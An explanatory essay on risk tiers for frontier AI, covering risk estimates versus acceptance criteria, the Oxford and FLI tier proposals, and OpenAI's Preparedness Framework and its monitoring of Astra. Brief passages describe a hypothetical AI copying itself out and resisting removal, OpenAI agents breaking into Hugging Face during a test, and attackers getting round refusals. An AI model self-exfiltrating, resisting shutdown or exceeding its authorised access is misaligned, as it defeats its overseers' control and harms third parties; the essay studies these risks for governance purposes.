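# Classifying frontier AI systems by risk: separating the scientific estimate from the policy decision

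## What a risk tier is and the two questions it answers

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what current technology can do. Governments, developers and researchers have proposed sorting them into risk tiers. A risk tier is a category of systems defined by stated cutoff values and subject to set obligations or safeguards. A system in a low tier might need little more than ordinary documentation, while one in a high tier might need outside testing before release. The idea has wide support in principle. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

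Placing a system in a risk tier requires answering two questions. The first is how likely the system is to cause some harm and how bad that harm would be. The second is how much of that risk people are willing to accept. Evidence can help answer the first question, but it cannot settle the second, which depends on what people value and on who gains and who stands to lose. A label such as "high risk" combines both answers, so two people can disagree about the label without noticing that one disputes the facts and the other disputes how much risk is acceptable. Much older classifications of threatened species, drugs and pesticides have the same problem.

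### Hazard, risk and the risk estimate

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely. Risk is the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. A vial of a dangerous virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as on a bus seat, but the risk is much greater on the bus. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the general management standard ISO 31000 treats risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. For frontier AI, they give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people.

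American food law once relied on hazard alone. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study of how US agencies judge dangerous chemicals, describes why regulators moved away from that. In 1958 Congress prohibited food additives found to cause cancer, so nobody had to work out how many people an additive would make ill. In 1962 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve cancer-causing drugs for farm animals, provided that no residue remained in the edible tissues. Chemists then improved their instruments until it became clear that some trace of a drug always remains, so no drug could meet that condition. During the 1970s the FDA proposed treating a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as insignificant. From then on the agency needed an estimate of the risk from each drug, as well as a judgment about how small a risk had to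 be before it could be ignored.

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely and how severe a harm is, with its uncertainty. Assessors draw on historical records, models and expert judgement. They may give the result as a figure, a range such as 1–5%, or words such as "likely" and "severe".

### Acceptance criteria, cut-offs and tiers

An acceptance criterion is the stated level of risk above which an activity is not tolerated without further measures. Koessler and colleagues call this a "risk threshold" and use "risk acceptance criteria" for a wider group that includes non-numerical rules, such as requiring that the people affected have consented or that the operator uses the best available technology. They give two numerical examples from other industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in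 a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

The British rule has two cut-offs and therefore three tiers. A cut-off is the value at which a system (or a species, or a substance) passes from one category to the next. In the middle tier, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which typically means that they may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

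A model's risk tier depends on both the estimated risk and where a government draws the line. Suppose a panel of experts estimates a 2% yearly chance that an AI model will contribute to a specified harm, such as a cyberattack that blacks out a large city. If one country starts its top tier at 1% and another starts at 5%, the model is in the top tier only in the first country, even though both governments accept the panel's estimate. Now suppose better tests lower the estimate to 0.8%. The model leaves the first country's top tier because the evidence changed, while the line stayed at 1%. Someone who sees only that a model has changed tier can't tell whether the estimate or the line moved.

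Obligations begin only after designation, the official act of placing a particular system, species or substance in a category. If a panel estimates a model's risk at 2% and the statutory threshold is 1%, the developer may still have no obligations until an authority compares the two figures and names the model.

### Capability thresholds

Few specialists would defend a risk estimate like 2% for a real AI model. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still saw no stable scientific consensus in the field. Developers have instead turned to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model that trigger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can check for such an ability far more easily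 than anyone can estimate the yearly chance of an attack.

Ability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, though. The danger a capable model poses also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what means they have, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues describe a way to set capability thresholds based on risk. A company or regulator first states how much risk is tolerable. It then draws up a risk model, which is a description of the ways an AI model could lead to harm. It uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk, without new safeguards, would exceed the tolerable amount. That level becomes the capability threshold.

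Companies did not seem to be working this way when the three authors looked. They mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely the harm was. A threshold set like that is closer to the 1958 ban on additives than to the nuclear regulator's figures, because it classifies a hazard. It also conceals a decision, since a developer that proceeds with a model below the threshold has accepted whatever risk the model carries, perhaps without writing down how much that is.

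Some laws rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is even less directly related to harm. Developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

### The 1983 Red Book

The 1983 study already mentioned, by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, is the classic statement of the division between estimating and deciding. A later National Academy of Sciences report, *Science and Decisions*, calls it the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after a decade of bitter argument over asbestos, saccharin, formaldehyde and other substances. New laws had given agencies wide powers to protect health, but many of their decisions rested on thin evidence. Scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer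 in humans, and had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances to see whether they could cause it. Because so much was left to interpretation, critics feared that policy would distort the science, and that an agency keen to regulate a chemical would interpret the data to support doing so.

Several reformers wanted to move scientific judgments out of the agencies. H.R. 638, a bill in Congress, would have set up a National Science Council to settle disputed scientific questions after a formal hearing. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry body, preferred an advisory panel under the National Academy of Sciences.

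The committee that wrote the Red Book gave each half of the work a name. Risk assessment means working out, from the available facts, what a hazard does to the health of the people exposed to it. An assessment has up to four steps:

- hazard identification, which establishes whether a substance causes a given effect;
- dose-response assessment, which relates the size of the exposure to the probability of the effect;
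- exposure assessment, which establishes how much of the substance people take in, and which people;
- risk characterization, which combines these into an overall estimate with its uncertainty.

Risk management is the weighing of policy options and the choice among them, in the light of the assessment and of engineering, social, economic and political concerns. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable, and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable, belong here. (The vocabulary has since shifted. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, "risk management" covers the whole process. "Risk analysis" is the estimating, and "risk evaluation" is the comparison of the result with criteria that the organisation chose at the outset.)

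The National Research Council committee's first recommendation was that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them. The committee considered and rejected placing the two in separate institutions, though people sometimes read the recommendation as a call for that. It argued that moving assessors to another organisation would not add to knowledge about the chemicals, and that missing knowledge was the basic problem. Assessors and regulators also need to talk to each other, since an agency revises its options repeatedly and needs new estimates as it does so. The committee had seen delays and mismatched priorities where they worked in different organisations. It granted that a separate body might help keep regulators' wishes out of the assessment, but its review of four agencies found no arrangement that clearly produced better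 assessments than the others. This evidence is modest because the agencies differed in their laws, staff and history, and the committee itself called any prediction about reorganisation "unavoidably judgmental".

The committee's other reason is that the estimate itself already contains policy. Where data are missing, assessors must choose among several scientifically plausible methods, and their choice can greatly change the result. The committee cited an earlier study that used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of the carcinogen dimethylnitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. A limit set at the highest of these doses would allow ninety times as much as one set at the lowest. The choice of method for converting doses from animals to humans could also change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. An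 assessor with no scientific ground for preferring one method may pick the more cautious one, but how cautious to be is a policy question. A new organisation would face the same question and be politically accountable for its answer.

The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to make them openly, through uniform guidelines written before they considered any particular chemical. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) restates that a standing policy, with exceptions where the science justifies them, is better than leaving the choices to individual assessors or to managers who want a certain result.

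### The choices inside a classification

Every tier scheme depends on decisions that its published categories may not reveal. One is whether to classify an AI model, a product built on the model, or one use of that product. The commitments companies made in South Korea allowed them to consider safeguards and the deployment setting when defining thresholds, so the same model might be in different tiers with and without its safeguards.

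Someone also has to choose what the scale measures, which could be deaths, economic damage, a level of ability or an amount of computation. A common unit such as expected deaths makes it possible to compare cyber risk with biological risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that sets separate capability thresholds for each may unintentionally tolerate much more risk in one field than in another.

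Whoever then sets the cut-offs between tiers has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A company that commits to a cut-off in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but the commitment also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate.

The standard of proof, which is easier to overlook, sets how sure the authority must be that a system has passed a cut-off before designating it, and what happens if the evidence falls short. Suppose the panel's estimate of 2% has a range of 0.5% to 6%, and the cut-off is 1%. If the authority must designate the model unless the developer shows that the risk is below 1%, the model goes into the top tier. If the authority must itself show that the risk is above 1%, the model stays out. Placing a system in the higher tier because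 the higher risk cannot be ruled out is called precautionary classification. The standard of proof also affects the estimate, because assessors need a rule for when evidence is sufficient, such as whether to require one positive animal study or two. Philosophers call the chance of error in either direction inductive risk.

Last, a designation must have consequences, such as barring release, requiring further tests, or obliging the company to notify its board or a regulator. Heavy consequences can influence the risk estimate itself. The Red Book warns that assessors may choose cautious methods for the chemicals their agency wants to regulate and less cautious ones for the rest.

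### Four questions for every case

For most of the 1970s, the US workplace safety agency got its science on risks mainly from an institute in another department, because Congress thought experts there would be less exposed to political influence.

Congress set the limit on acceptable risk for food additives in 1958, and the FDA tried to set its own for animal drugs. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit for frontier AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

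The body that designates a system's risk tier may also have made the risk estimate, or it may only receive the estimate from another body. For example, a 1981 law required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult a scientific panel before writing rules on products suspected of causing cancer. The commission had to consider the panel's findings but apparently did not have to follow them.

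A legislature can overrule the result of a risk classification. When saccharin was about to come off the American market, Congress passed a special law to keep it on sale.

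## The 2025 Oxford proposal for tiers based on expected harm

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. *Risk Tiers* proposes sorting advanced AI systems by expected harm and fixing in advance which safeguards each tier requires. For a single kind of event, expected harm is the event's probability multiplied by its severity. Caputo and colleagues wanted a common scheme because each company had built its own, which made it hard to work out the total risk society was accepting from them.

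### Likelihood and severity

Caputo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. An assessor estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then finds the tier on a grid of likelihood against severity. An 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

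These pairs fit a single cut-off on expected harm only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. It must be more than 17 times as bad for a 5% chance of it to be unacceptable while an 85% chance of the minor harm is acceptable (0.85 ÷ 0.05). It must be less than 95 times as bad for a 1% chance of it to be acceptable while a 95% chance of the minor harm is not (0.95 ÷ 0.01). An attack that kills thousands is surely more than 95 times as bad as an insignificant harm. For harms that far apart, the grid needs a separate limit for each severity, and somebody has to choose those limits.

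Some regulators deliberately don't set limits by expected harm alone. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, and one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100. The larger accident must be a hundred times less likely, although it kills only ten times as many people. Whether to be especially averse to large disasters is a value judgement, and anyone who classifies risks only by expected deaths has chosen to give large disasters no extra weight.

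### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose terrorists attempt a certain kind of attack 10 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 a year. A company then releases a model that raises the attackers' success rate to 2%. Expected deaths rise to 200 a year, so the model adds 100.

The 100 additional deaths per year are an average. A successful attack used to happen about once a decade and now happens about once every five years, so in most years nobody dies.

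Suppose a government places models in the lowest tier if they add fewer than 50 expected deaths a year, in the highest if they add more than 500, and in the middle otherwise. The model then belongs in the middle tier. The table shows where it would belong if the assessors' estimate of one factor were off by ten times.

| True value of the factor | Added expected deaths a year | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|
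| As estimated | 100 | Middle |
| 1 attempt a year | 10 | Lowest |
| 100 attempts a year | 1,000 | Highest |
| Success rises from 1% to 1.1% | 10 | Lowest |
| Success rises from 1% to 11% | 1,000 | Highest |
| 100 deaths per success | 10 | Lowest |
| 10,000 deaths per success | 1,000 | Highest |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. If two factors are both ten times too low, an estimate of 100 should be 10,000.

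Caputo and colleagues would address this with safety buffers, which are margins that keep borderline systems out of a tier that is too low. The buffer would be larger where measurement is worse and in the higher tiers, where anyone who wanted to shrink it would also face a heavier burden of proof. With a tenfold buffer, the highest tier in the example would start at 50 added deaths instead of 500, so it would include the model even though the estimate was still 100. The size of the measurement error is a scientific matter, but making the developer bear the consequences of that error is precautionary classification, which is a policy choice.

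Whether a tenfold error matters depends on how close the estimate is to the limit. Koessler and colleagues report a survey of existing limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is one in 10,000, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion. The invented model adds one successful attack per decade, which is a thousand times the British limit, so it would still exceed both limits if the estimate were ten times too high. The two limits are only loosely comparable because they cover different activities, but they differ by a factor of 100,000, so governments could easily disagree more about the limit than assessors do about the estimate.

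### The baseline for marginal risk

The 100 added deaths are a marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and some baseline without it. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers it creates. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

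The right baseline is less clear. It could be a world without current AI systems, or a world with them that may or may not include the company's own earlier models. Koessler and colleagues also see a danger in counting models that rivals are expected to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

By April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues had found developers using several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows without anyone detecting it. Suppose, in the invented example, that each new model raises the attackers' success rate by 0.4 percentage points over the model before it. Each model then adds 40 expected deaths a year and goes into the lowest tier. After ten releases, the success rate has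 reached 5% and expected deaths have risen from 100 to 500 a year, but every new model has still been placed in the lowest tier. Competitors' models are an even weaker baseline, because two companies selling equally dangerous models can each truthfully claim to add nothing to what the other already offers.

European transport regulation has a comparative rule that avoids this defect by requiring a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. The AI versions allow a small increase in risk each time, and these increases can add up. Using a world without AI as a fixed baseline would stop this drift, but after some years nobody could observe that world.

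Adding up different risks raises a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks and often leave out how to combine them, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators combined risks for rocket launches. The regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced the three with a joint limit of 100 in a million. These risks were easy to add because all three hazards kill people, but a cyberattack, a leak of private data and a loss of public trust have no such common unit.

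### Estimates so far

The most detailed attempt at the kind of estimate the Oxford scheme needs comes from cybersecurity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state institutions. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success to get the expected loss in dollars per year. They first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI, then asked how each would change if the attackers had a model able to solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, two standard tests of hacking ability.

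The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that nobody can calculate that change directly because the links between capability and harm are too complex. The group therefore relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. They gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

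The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which cut off extreme values and lowered the average, so the method may explain much of the apparent fall.

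Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller businesses. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold, which is enough to change the tier in the invented example.

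The human estimates were also so skewed that their mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. An agency that compared the mean with a cut-off could therefore place a model in a higher tier than an agency that used the median. Expected harm is a mean, so the Oxford definition implicitly uses the mean.

Some experts had trouble with the task. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published them so that experts could see exactly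 where they disagree. That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but it does not make them fit for assigning tiers.

Estimates of biological risk depend even more on opinion. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

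Some forecasters later saw the results of a randomised trial, run by Active Site, of whether mid-2025 language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) had predicted the results better than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also judged that such an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill. Expected-harm tiers require this sort of link between a test result and a risk, although the link is still a matter of judgement. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so their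 agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### When the numbers are too poor

Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative tiers wherever modelling is possible. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because it has a long record of attacks to serve as a baseline and AI will probably cause minor harms there before major ones. Murray and colleagues, however, had difficulty with the data, because attackers publish little about their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and published values for the same statistic vary widely.

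Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios where numbers would be too uncertain. Assessors would choose a representative set of harmful scenarios, then assign the top tier to a scenario that happened in full and lower tiers to partial versions. In an invented example, an AI system that tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers might be in a lower tier than one that succeeded and then resisted removal. Scenarios are meant for harms such as loss of control over an AI system, whose severity could vary enormously, and damage to fundamental rights, which may never fit a numerical scale. Capability tiers would be used only for risks that suit neither numbers nor scenarios.

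A year earlier, Koessler and colleagues gave capabilities a larger role. They wanted companies to decide whether to release a model based mainly on capability thresholds, which would be set with the help of a risk limit.

Koessler and colleagues favor stating a risk limit partly because it leaves the choice of safeguards open. A regulator sets the tolerable level, and companies look for the cheapest way to meet it. The drawback is that the regulator must check every company's estimate and may have to make its own. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on potential attackers. To discourage assessors from producing estimates that suit them, Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning different assessors to different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring an agent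 or releasing it, so that no single assessor determines the total.

The Oxford proposal treats risk estimates as too uncertain for a risk limit to settle a decision. It would even let a company keep a capability threshold that the company's own estimate showed to be too lax, if the capability brought large benefits or the estimate seemed unreliable. This is a sensible response to unreliable estimates, but it restores much of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance was meant to remove.

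In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds, without stating the likelihood or severity of harm that the thresholds were based on. A company without an acceptance criterion struggles to justify its safeguards because it cannot show how much risk they need to remove. The companies also often left out the safety margins that the European Union's code of practice requires.

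### Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes classifying a system by how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. This avoids estimating risk at the point of classification. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers did not train it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

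| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
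| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in RT4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. The institute places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in RT1 because it is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. It places OpenAI's o3 in RT2 because o3 is both general and intelligent.

An official can apply this scheme without knowing how many terrorists there are or what they want, but counting a system's strengths can be a poor way to judge its potential harm. The institute lists MuZero, a program that taught itself board games and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. The institute's rule therefore puts MuZero in RT2, two tiers above a system with no strengths, though the expected harm from a game-playing program is tiny. A system that was superb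 at designing toxins but could do nothing else would be in RT1 and could be trained without being registered. Tiers based on expected harm would presumably reverse the order of these two systems.

The scheme also requires a risk estimate before a company can deploy an RT2 system. The company must show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, which requires the same uncertain calculation as the Oxford tiers. Somebody still has to choose that level.

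### Repeated classification

Caputo and colleagues would classify a system several times. The first classification comes before pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers can roughly predict a model's abilities from the planned computation, data and design, and this forecast gives a provisional tier. Some safeguards, such as protecting the model from theft during training, have to start immediately. Tests follow during pretraining, at its end, and after the later training that shapes how the model responds to users.

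A model may need to be reclassified after release, because its risk can rise if someone discovers a new way around its safeguards or a skilled group of attackers appears. In the invented example, if attempts increased from 10 to 100 a year, the model would move to the highest tier even though it had not changed. Retesting every old model would be expensive, so Caputo and colleagues suggest testing one representative of each group of similar models. They admit that nobody has established whether similar models respond alike to new techniques.

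A company could then try to bring its model down a tier by adding safeguards. Under one approach, it gets a risk budget and can choose any measures that reduce the risk enough, subject to reporting or outside audit. Under the other, a regulator prescribes certain measures regardless of cost, which may be preferable while the science is young or if the regulator distrusts the company's calculations. Both approaches depend on the safeguards continuing to work. If refusals kept the attackers' success rate at 1.2%, the invented model would add only 20 deaths and drop to the lowest tier, but this would last only until someone found a way around the refusals. Caputo and colleagues conclude that extremely capable systems may belong in the unacceptable tier for as long as attackers can remove their safeguards.

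### Benefits and the choice of an acceptable level

Keeping a useful system off the market also means losing its benefits, and Caputo and colleagues accept that large benefits might justify releasing even a high-risk system. For now, though, they want to base tiers mainly on harm, because they see no good way to predict how much a particular model will contribute to curing cancer, or to compare economic growth with deaths from a terrorist attack.

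Leaving benefits for a later step is difficult, because people tolerate more risk from an activity that brings them more. A limit set without regard to benefits therefore still implies some view of what the activity is worth. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits may properly be left out when applying a limit but should always count when setting it. Shipping regulators have tried to account for benefits explicitly by adopting aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect advances in basic science.

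Caputo and colleagues say that governments and the public should choose the level, even though companies have most of the expertise and currently run most of the process. They acknowledge that how to choose it "remains undetermined". As starting points they mention surveys of the people affected and revealed preferences, meaning the risks people already accept in daily life. Regulators have used revealed preferences before, such as the risks people accept when driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas a person killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Surveys would at least give the people at risk a say, though they would have to base their answers on estimates that differ tenfold.

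The experts at the Oxford meeting did not settle which body should run the tiers. They agreed that the existing mix of companies, governments and outside evaluators was probably not the best one.

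## Developers that classify their own models

The companies that build frontier models were already running their own classification schemes while the Oxford experts were debating who should run a common one. OpenAI published its first scheme in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields where a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route.

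| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
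| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

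OpenAI's framework defines the severity of harm in its acceptance criterion but not the acceptable likelihood. OpenAI may release a High or Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not give that phrase a probability. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, an organisation sets its criteria at the outset. OpenAI instead leaves the acceptable likelihood to whoever makes the decision, so two executives could accept very different chances of a thousand deaths and both claim to have followed the framework.

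OpenAI's risk estimate and its decision about safeguards also use different baselines. It measures the biological help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, so that a series of small increases does not go unnoticed. When it judges safeguards, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

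### From test to decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a pass mark for each in advance. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside testing. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a passing score alone does not determine its finding.

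A separate Safeguards Report sets out the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

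This is close to the conceptual distinction in the Red Book, since one report describes what the model can do and another supports the decision about it. The people involved are less separate than the reports. One committee determines the model's tier, judges the safeguards and recommends what to do. The executives it advises appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it.

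In the first version of the framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team that reported to the advisory group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for the three fields all reported to its head of safety.

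### Precautionary classification

OpenAI has repeatedly treated a model as High without concluding that it was. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for a High model in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution, and acknowledged in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

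By December, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to a short Bloomberg notice titled *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Again, OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

This kind of caution makes sense because a model that fails a test may only have needed a better prompt, better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

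OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) builds precaution into the estimate itself. OpenAI gave Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, four tests for the High threshold in biology. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because the score may otherwise understate the knowledge of a model trained to refuse dangerous questions.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
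|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reported that Astra had passed three of the four. Anyone who counted refusals as failures would report two. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three passed tests have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that further laboratory studies might change this. The treatment of refusals is a good example of what the Red Book committee called risk assessment policy. It is a reasonable choice, but a reader who sees only the word "High" can't tell whether OpenAI believes the model is dangerous or merely can't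 show that it isn't. (A later section takes up the randomised trial of laboratory skills.)

OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical threshold in biology. It used four tests of skills related to designing new biological threats, three of them new, and Astra passed none. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a viral shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. OpenAI calls its pass marks preliminary, and set those for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It nevertheless concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. The results may well justify that conclusion, but showing that a model failed provisional tests is a weaker standard of proof than ruling out the ability. OpenAI had used the stricter standard to place earlier models in High.

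### Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. It imposed stricter isolation and network controls, encrypted the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

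OpenAI was also responding to an accident. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of these agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay came from the possible Critical rating.

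OpenAI attributes one measure specifically to the finding of 7 August: it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had already begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

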